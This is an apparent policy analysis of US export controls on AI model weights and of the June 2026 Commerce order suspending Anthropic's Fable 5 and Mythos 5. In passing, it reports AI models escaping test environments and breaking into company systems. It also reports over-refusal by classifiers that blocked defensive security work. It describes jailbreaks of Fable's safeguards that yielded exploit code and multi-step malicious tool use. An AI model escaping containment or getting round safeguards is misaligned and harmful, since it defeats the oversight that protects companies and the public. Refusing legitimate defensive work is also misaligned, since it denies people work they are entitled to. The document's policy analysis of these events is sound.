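Under this policy, training a model for a Chinese company requires a license only if the exporter or American supporter knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster advised clients to treat a Chinese customer's plan to use the chips for training as a warning sign, and then to investigate what the model is for. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

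The policy statement covers chips and services rather than weights themselves, but the part about support might still apply to some transfers of weights. If an American developer gave a Chinese company a closed model to use as the starting point for a military-intelligence system, BIS could argue that the developer was assisting the training of the new model. The argument would be stronger if the developer's engineers also helped.

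BIS has also restricted some weights through chip licenses. In January 2026 it revised its policy for licensing certain advanced chips to China and Macau. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a condition that bars the transfer of weights trained on these chips to any user not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Because the condition covers only weights trained on the licensed chips, it can restrict what a Chinese buyer does with a model it trained on them, but it doesn't apply to a model that an American developer trained in Texas and sent abroad.

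## Why published weights fall outside the rules

A developer in the United States can post a model's weights on a public website without an export license, however dangerous the model may be, because a decades-old general rule excludes published software and technology from the EAR. This was true even while the EAR included 4E091, because that entry never covered open models.

### What counts as published

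The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, treats unclassified software or technology as published once anyone can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The public must therefore be able to get the file and be free to pass it on. BIS's examples include placing something in a public library, handing it out without limit at a trade show, and posting it on a website open to the public. Publishers can charge for access, since a subscription counts if any individual who wants one can buy it.

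BIS's chapter on scope excludes published items from the EAR, which frees the exporter from much more than a license exception would. BIS can set terms for an exception, as it did with the security standards in the January 2025 rule, but it cannot require testing as a condition of exporting an item that is outside the EAR. The catch-all controls on exporting items no longer apply either, although those on American support still might.

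Published weights are outside the EAR whether they count as software or technology, and if they are neither, BIS never had an item to control.

### Encryption software and gun files

The best-known exception BIS has made to this rule is for strong encryption software. In *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, BIS explains that it controls such software "because of this functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas the code may convey. Someone abroad can use the program to keep secrets from American intelligence even if they don't understand how it works.

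For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated posting encryption source code on the internet as an export. According to a 2009 BIS page, developers could post public code without a review if they sent the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. BIS then relaxed the rules in stages. In 2011 it stopped applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to mass-market encryption programs that had been properly classified and made public. One of its reasons, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*, was that anyone can download a public program.

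Publishing encryption source code can still carry a small duty to notify the government. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that public source code using standard encryption is outside the EAR without any notice. A developer whose code uses "non-standard cryptography" (roughly, methods that are secret or that no recognized standards body has adopted) must still email the code's web address or a copy of the code to BIS and to a government encryption coordinator. If the code moves to a new address, the developer must email them again.

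BIS went further with guns. Since 2020 it has required an export license for certain files for making firearms even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

In both cases BIS was concerned with what a machine can do with the file, and it could easily make the same argument about model weights. But the encryption rule requires only an email, and the gun rule covers a narrow class of files. BIS doesn't require anyone to test the code or the gun before posting the files.

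### Hard cases

The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under an MIT license on June 13, 2026, the day after Commerce's order to Anthropic, according to Lawfare. That license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, so the weights clearly count as published. Other open models come with limits on commercial use, but their weights probably count as published too, because BIS's definition concerns restrictions on sharing the file. In the encryption rules, BIS treats source code as public even if its author charges a royalty on commercial products that other people develop with it. Weights might not count as published if the license forbade users to share them.

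**Terms and identity checks.** If a developer requires people to accept terms before downloading, the weights are arguably still available to the public as long as anyone can accept and the terms allow redistribution, though some compliance offices are stricter. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a public website as one "with no access controls". An identity check is harder to reconcile with the definition, especially if the developer turns people away. Weights that go only to approved cancer researchers are not published, so BIS can still regulate them, unlike weights released to everyone.

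If an employee steals a closed model's weights and posts them on a file-sharing site, the weights may count as published, because nothing in BIS's definition requires the owner's consent. BIS once considered a similar problem in a set of questions and answers, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2011), about a scientist whose government grant required clearance before publication. It answered that publishing the paper was not subject to the EAR, although publishing without the clearance could bring penalties under other laws. But the scientist wrote the paper, whereas a thief has no right to let anyone copy stolen weights, so the owner could argue that copyright and trade secret law still restrict their dissemination. If the literal reading is correct, a thief could end BIS's jurisdiction over a model by posting it publicly rather than selling it to one buyer.

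**Private fine-tunes.** A company in Texas downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records and doesn't release the result. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* warns that a program isn't public merely because it incorporates open-source code. Such a program is a new item, which the exporter has to evaluate as a whole. By the same reasoning, the company's model is unpublished. If weights are an item at all, the model is subject to the EAR, since BIS claims jurisdiction over everything in the United States. This would be true even if the original model came from Beijing.

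**Weights awaiting release.** The results of fundamental research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). A university laboratory would often qualify. A company that keeps its weights as a trade secret until launch has a weaker claim, so a copy it sends to a foreign partner a month early is probably still unpublished. The launch itself is not controlled. In an older version of the questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, BIS told a researcher who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal that the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

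**Hosted models.** Fable's users received only its answers, never the weights, so they had no model to pass on. This weakens the "plausible out" that the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggested Anthropic might have in this definition, which exempts software that has spread widely. The argument would compare signing up for Fable, which anyone could do, to subscribing to a magazine, but a magazine's subscribers receive the magazine itself. Arguing that users "receive" a hosted model would also make it easier for Commerce to claim that giving them access is an export.

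### Publishing to avoid a test

Suppose BIS required developers to evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before exporting its unpublished weights. A Californian company would have to test its model before sending a private copy to a hospital group in São Paulo. But it could skip the test by posting the weights publicly, where both the hospitals and a criminal gang could download them.

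*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the January 2025 rule created an incentive to publish weights. The rule covered closed models trained abroad on American chips, but it stopped applying to a model once the developer published the weights. CSIS called open release an "escape hatch" and expected it to appeal to countries outside the circle of favored allies.

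It is unclear how many companies would publish their weights to avoid testing. A developer that makes its money selling access to a closed model would be giving away its product. Companies would be more tempted if they make their money from something else, such as chips or advertising, or were already undecided about releasing their weights.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how a testing company's mistake in setting up a cybersecurity test let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no sense in excusing that version from tests that its predecessor would have to pass.

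### Whether controlling open weights is futile

Critics usually reply that controls on public files don't work. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. An article in Just Security similarly predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and proposed looking at each model's risks and choosing a suitable way to release it. These are arguments against deciding which foreigners may have a file, but hardly against testing, since somebody has to measure a model's risks before choosing how to release it.

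A related objection is that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy accepts that removing them sometimes takes only minutes, and describes a researcher who asked a modified Chinese open model how to make poliovirus and got an answer. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This response seems the weakest part of the case, because the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better answer is that the tests that matter for an open model are those run without safeguards.

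MacCarthy is more persuasive about enforcement. Most people get open weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large American cloud service, and US law can reach both. A ban would make the files inconvenient for ordinary businesses to use, though it would not eliminate them. It would hinder determined criminals and foreign intelligence services much less, and they are the main reason to test for dangerous capabilities.

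Opponents also fear losing the market to China. Lawfare presents the release of GLM-5.2 as the market's response to the order against Anthropic, and notes that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Neither model could have been built so soon after the order, but Z.ai did advertise that customers anywhere could download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, argued that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open releases on every continent.

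The benefit of requiring tests before release depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and notes that the gap had since narrowed. By July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. If a Chinese open model can already do what an American one can, holding back the American one for tests protects nobody from that ability. The benefit comes when an American developer is about to publish a model that can do something no open model yet can. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence about the added risk from such releases to justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out for future models.

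### The debate in the summer of 2026

The argument became urgent in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights on July 27. Uren describes a coordinated response from the US government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Dean Ball of OpenAI and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained K3's performance.

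Uren opposed a ban, partly because an open model had helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in that month. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the company's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Uren still expected open models to be capable of such a break-in soon.

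American developers were divided. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies warned policymakers about powerful open models. Critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks saw a risk that the largest companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Then 77 organizations signed a letter defending open weights. Three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban.

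Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer. In the post, Anthropic gave biology as a reason for doubt, since a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense could take years to prepare. Amodei thought testing before release should settle such questions.

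The measures officials threatened would not have produced any tests. The Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, but an American who downloads K3 is importing it. The complaint about Chinese models was also largely commercial. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that if China is giving models away below cost to damage an American industry, the government should treat this as dumping and provide evidence of the injury.

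In August the White House completed a voluntary program for reviewing AI models, but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the program apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the omission partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new startup lobby, the Little Tech Association. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the program's coverage as unknown to outsiders.

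### Where export controls could still act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, takes a position between the two camps. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), he argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints".

The existing rules offer a few possible points of control. BIS can control the chips needed to run a large model, even if the weights are free. It can also claim jurisdiction over a private version that someone has fine-tuned from an open one. A third possibility is a model's answers. In an earlier article for Just Security, Khawam argued that leading models can probably generate export-controlled technical information, and that this problem remains whatever the government does about weights. But these controls would come after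 publication or apply to something other than the published file. A test meant to inform the decision to publish has to come before the first upload, and BIS currently has no authority it can use at that stage.

### What BIS would have to change

BIS wrote the exclusion for published items into its own regulations, so it could amend it without waiting for Congress, as it did for gun files. To require tests before publication, it would need to make several changes together:

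1. Add an exception to § 734.7 so that the weights of certain models stay subject to the EAR after publication.
2. Add a matching exception for fundamental research. Otherwise a laboratory could claim that its weights were research results it had always intended to publish.
3. Treat posting weights on a public website as an export, as BIS did for encryption source code.
4. Require a license for these weights, through a new entry on the control list or by some other route. Without this they would probably be EAR99.

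BIS could then offer a license exception to developers who file evaluation results, or make testing a condition of individual licenses. A milder version would copy the encryption rules and require only notice, with the test results attached. It would need a waiting period, because an email sent at the moment of posting gives officials no time to read the results or object. Any such system would also raise free-speech questions, and Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* for building in protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

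The new rule would restrict American developers the most. A Chinese company that uploads weights from Beijing exports nothing from the United States. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the weights if the company had trained them on American chips, as it did for closed models in January 2025, but it would have trouble making a company in Beijing run the tests. BIS would have more influence over Hugging Face and other American hosts. A copy of the Chinese model on a server in Virginia would be an item in the United States, so the host might need a license to offer it to users abroad. The host could run the tests itself or take the model down, but either way foreign users could still download it from a server in China, unless the Chinese government goes ahead with its own export restrictions.

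## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement on June 30, after Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards and CAISI tested them. This is the closest the United States has come to using export controls to make a developer test a frontier model.

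### The executive order and the launch

On June 2, ten days before the order against the two Anthropic models, President Trump signed an executive order about testing advanced models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the classified process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

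Trump's order did not require a model to achieve any particular result. It also said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer stops officials from relying on that section to create a licensing system, but it does not ban licensing altogether. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, which include Commerce's export powers under ECRA.

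The order did not explicitly assign CAISI a role. According to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to lead on AI. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, well before the framework was due. The two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

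Government testers had already examined Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break the model's safeguards by the company's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, a rule that only required government testing before release would not have prevented the order, because Fable had already undergone that testing.

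### The letter of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which also had access to Fable, found a way around its safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12.

The two sides disagree about what happened that day. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote in a post that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "to fix the jailbreak or de-deploy the model", and that Amodei had refused (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*). A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox that officials gave no details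 in the first call and just wanted Fable taken down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. He could have been willing to fix the fault while refusing to withdraw the product that afternoon.

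The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its requirement that Anthropic, "until further notice", apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries might get hold of the models, but gave no facts to support this. Reporters who saw the letter did not mention any test that Anthropic could pass to have the requirement lifted.

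Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but Anthropic complied as if it did. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. As written, it would have covered the British government's testers too, although they were among the people most likely to find further weaknesses.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

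If that is right, taking Fable away from foreigners didn't deprive them of this ability. But officials worried about what else a bypass might unlock. Sacks argued that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so anyone who got past the guardrails would have Mythos. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Fable's full cyber abilities.

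Anthropic denied this, explaining that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer some of these requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by the end of June to be minor.

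Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute make this harder to accept. Its testers also got past the safeguards, and after two more days of work they could sometimes get the model to use software tools to take several malicious steps in a row. Their results suggest that an attacker with more time could have gone further than Amazon did, even though nobody had publicly demonstrated a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the institute's work had influenced the order.

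On June 14, more than 100 outside security experts, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published a letter asking Commerce to lift the order. They argued that the Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (SC Media, 2026). They also thought the bypass only allowed a kind of code review that defenders need. They wanted officials to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks (SecurityWeek, 2026). Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read a report on the vulnerability at Anthropic's request and thought the danger was significantly overblown.

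Their argument is a strong criticism of singling out one company, but a weaker case that there was nothing to worry about, since several models could be dangerous at once. The security writer Bruce Schneier, also quoted by Tsai, thought the real problem was the general growth of AI capabilities and that action against one model wouldn't help.

### Allies and Congress

The order treated a hospital in Denmark the same as the Chinese army. The January 2025 rule had exempted most companies from allied countries, but Lutnick's letter did not. The European Commission responded that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier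 AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

The EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) pointed out that the EU had to negotiate with the White House, rather than Anthropic, to regain it. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied reactions as mixed, but notes that leading critics considered the order self-defeating because it pushed allies away.

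Allied governments objected mainly to losing access because of their nationality. A testing requirement alone would not cause this problem, because a model's test results don't depend on who its customers are.

In Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick to explain the standards behind the decision. Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent 12 questions on June 18 and requested answers by June 26. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who took part in them. The members also wanted to know:

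- whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard
- whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order
- what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement, restore public access or grant a license
- whether other developers had received similar letters or would receive them

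The third of these matters most for whether export controls can require testing. If Commerce had a standard for restoring access, it could have told Anthropic and everyone else what a model had to do to meet it. No reply from Commerce seems to have become public.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, in person or by video. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed the government's security concerns.

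Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable stayed offline. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, in a letter first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies in an annex. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos to these organizations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees.

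Commerce released Mythos first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. This fits the way export controls work, since they are largely about who receives an item. Commerce had a list of everyone who would receive Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable. Semafor reported that officials had been concerned about earlier Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

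Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that the letter gave no details of these. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

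For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases, though CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9 percent. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards.

A block rate of 99 percent may be less protective than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

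1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic also said that whatever still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

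The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, especially during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. Security professionals had already complained that Fable refused too much defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A model that refused every question about software would block the Amazon technique every time but would be useless to defenders. A test that counted only successful bypasses would still rate that model highly. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but didn't publish a rate for them.

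Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30. By then the models had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos remained limited to approved American organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other Glasswing members.

### What Anthropic promised

According to the June 30 letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes the letter from a copy that Reuters saw.

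The last three words were new. Four days earlier, Lutnick had mentioned a commitment only for the two models under the order. Anthropic had now also agreed to cooperate on models that it had not yet released and that no export control had covered.

Anthropic published four more detailed commitments the same day:

- **Access before release.** Designated government partners will get early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. They can run their own evaluations before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
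- **Information about jailbreaks.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- **Joint research.** It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

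The first commitment resembles a testing requirement, and it covers safeguards as well as abilities. But Anthropic didn't say how many days the testers would have, who would decide which models qualified, or what would happen if the government disliked the results. The commitment also partly continued existing work, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

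Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale could help officials decide when to act, but in June it was still only a draft by the companies, and nobody had agreed on a score that would justify taking a model offline.

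### A testing condition or a bargain

A written testing condition would specify in advance which tests are required, who must run them and what result is good enough. Commerce published nothing like this in June. Even after Lutnick had cleared Mythos, Wingrove and Metz could not determine what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* did not establish this either when the controls ended.

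There doesn't seem to have been a license either. Lutnick narrowed the requirement and then removed it, so Commerce never had to grant a license with conditions attached. Unlike breaking a license condition, breaking a promise mentioned in a letter that ends a license requirement is presumably not a violation in itself. Lutnick's main way to enforce Anthropic's promises was to bring back the controls, which the department could do if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

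In practice, though, the order worked much like a condition, because Anthropic could not get its best models back until it had satisfied officials. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". So the government used its export powers to obtain a safety fix and further testing from a developer that had objected to the order.

It is less clear how much the test results mattered. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce had shut Fable down while it had the old safeguards, so this praise can't explain why the model was too dangerous on June 12 but acceptable on June 30. The detailed results might explain it, but they are not public. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, complained to Commerce in August that CAISI had stopped publishing such work.

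Officially, Lutnick lifted the controls because BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Diversion normally means goods reach someone who isn't supposed to have them. The new classifier limited what a Chinese intelligence officer could get from Fable, but didn't make it harder for the officer to open an account. BIS therefore seems to have accepted that better safeguards can reduce a diversion risk. That reasoning would help BIS justify testing safeguards in future cases.

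The arrangement was therefore a bargain struck during a ban, and testing was one part of it. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, probably faster than BIS could have written a rule. But other developers could not tell from the outcome whether their own models would be acceptable. Commerce might ask them for more, or for something unrelated to safety. This is a particular concern because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models.

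Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, made much the same point in a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quoted, warning of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposals flawed but at least predictable. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create it through a transparent process based on technical facts, with the same rules for every frontier developer.

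### OpenAI's staged release and the threat of further orders

On June 26, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers approved by the government. The company sent officials the customers' names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and temporary, and did not want it to become the "long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

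CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a public launch on July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the disclaimer in the June 2 order.

Officials thus obtained tests and a delayed release from OpenAI without any publicly known export order. Export controls may still have influenced OpenAI, which knew that Commerce had taken a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

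Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly explained the order to Congress at a hearing on July 14. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said they didn't have to. Developers could not learn from these answers what result would have kept Fable online.

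Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also called the controls a step toward objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether public rules for evaluating frontier models would follow, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen."

At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary program. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June 2 order. A developer can still legally decline to submit its model for testing, but BIS might respond with a license requirement.

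No similar order against another AI developer seems to have become public since. This is only weak evidence that Commerce has sent none, because BIS does not publish these letters. The public learned of Anthropic's letter within hours because the company announced it and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable. A developer that received a letter before launching a model could comply without any customer noticing.

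## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

When Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a license in June 2026, it treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting it. BIS's regulations and earlier guidance mostly suggest otherwise. This section starts with the exact definitions and applies them to cases, from easiest to hardest. All the cases assume that unpublished weights are an item subject to the EAR, which is itself uncertain.

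An American who takes a controlled file to Paris on a laptop has exported it, because an ordinary export depends on where the item goes. A deemed export happens inside the United States and depends on who receives the technology or source code. BIS treats it as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Its definition of a deemed export covers "otherwise transferring" the technology or source code as well as releasing it.

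A "release" happens only when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on technology or source code in speech or writing. For a user in Toronto, Commerce has to show that something controlled left the country, while for a foreign student in Chicago, it has to show that someone released or transferred the model to the student.

### Weights on a server abroad

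An American developer that copies its weights from Virginia to a data center in Frankfurt has exported them, even if it owns the data center and customers never see the file. Sending that copy to São Paulo would be a reexport, and giving it to another German company would be an in-country transfer.

Under BIS's rules, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, using a US government standard or something equally effective. The owner must not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, but no third party may have the means to decrypt it. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights with a German cloud company without exporting them, as long as the company doesn't have the key.

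A computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and BIS anticipated that someone might send the encrypted file first and the key later. Anyone who hands over a key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. The person who uses the key to release the technology also needs permission, even without knowing that it is controlled. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a hacker who breaks into a database is therefore responsible for the release, and the unwitting victim is not. By that reasoning, a developer does not make an illegal export when Chinese hackers steal its weights, unless it conspired with them or knew what they would do.

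The rules may still have a gap if an American company sends encrypted weights to its own servers in Frankfurt, where only its American staff can decrypt them. No foreign person inspects the file, so the company could argue that it has neither exported nor released anything. BIS would probably reply that the exclusion covers weights only while they are encrypted, and that there is now a working copy in Germany. In January 2025 BIS evidently expected American companies to need permission for this, since it wrote them a license exception for storing weights abroad. It could remove the doubt by stating in any new rule that decrypting weights abroad counts as an export.

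### A foreign employee in California

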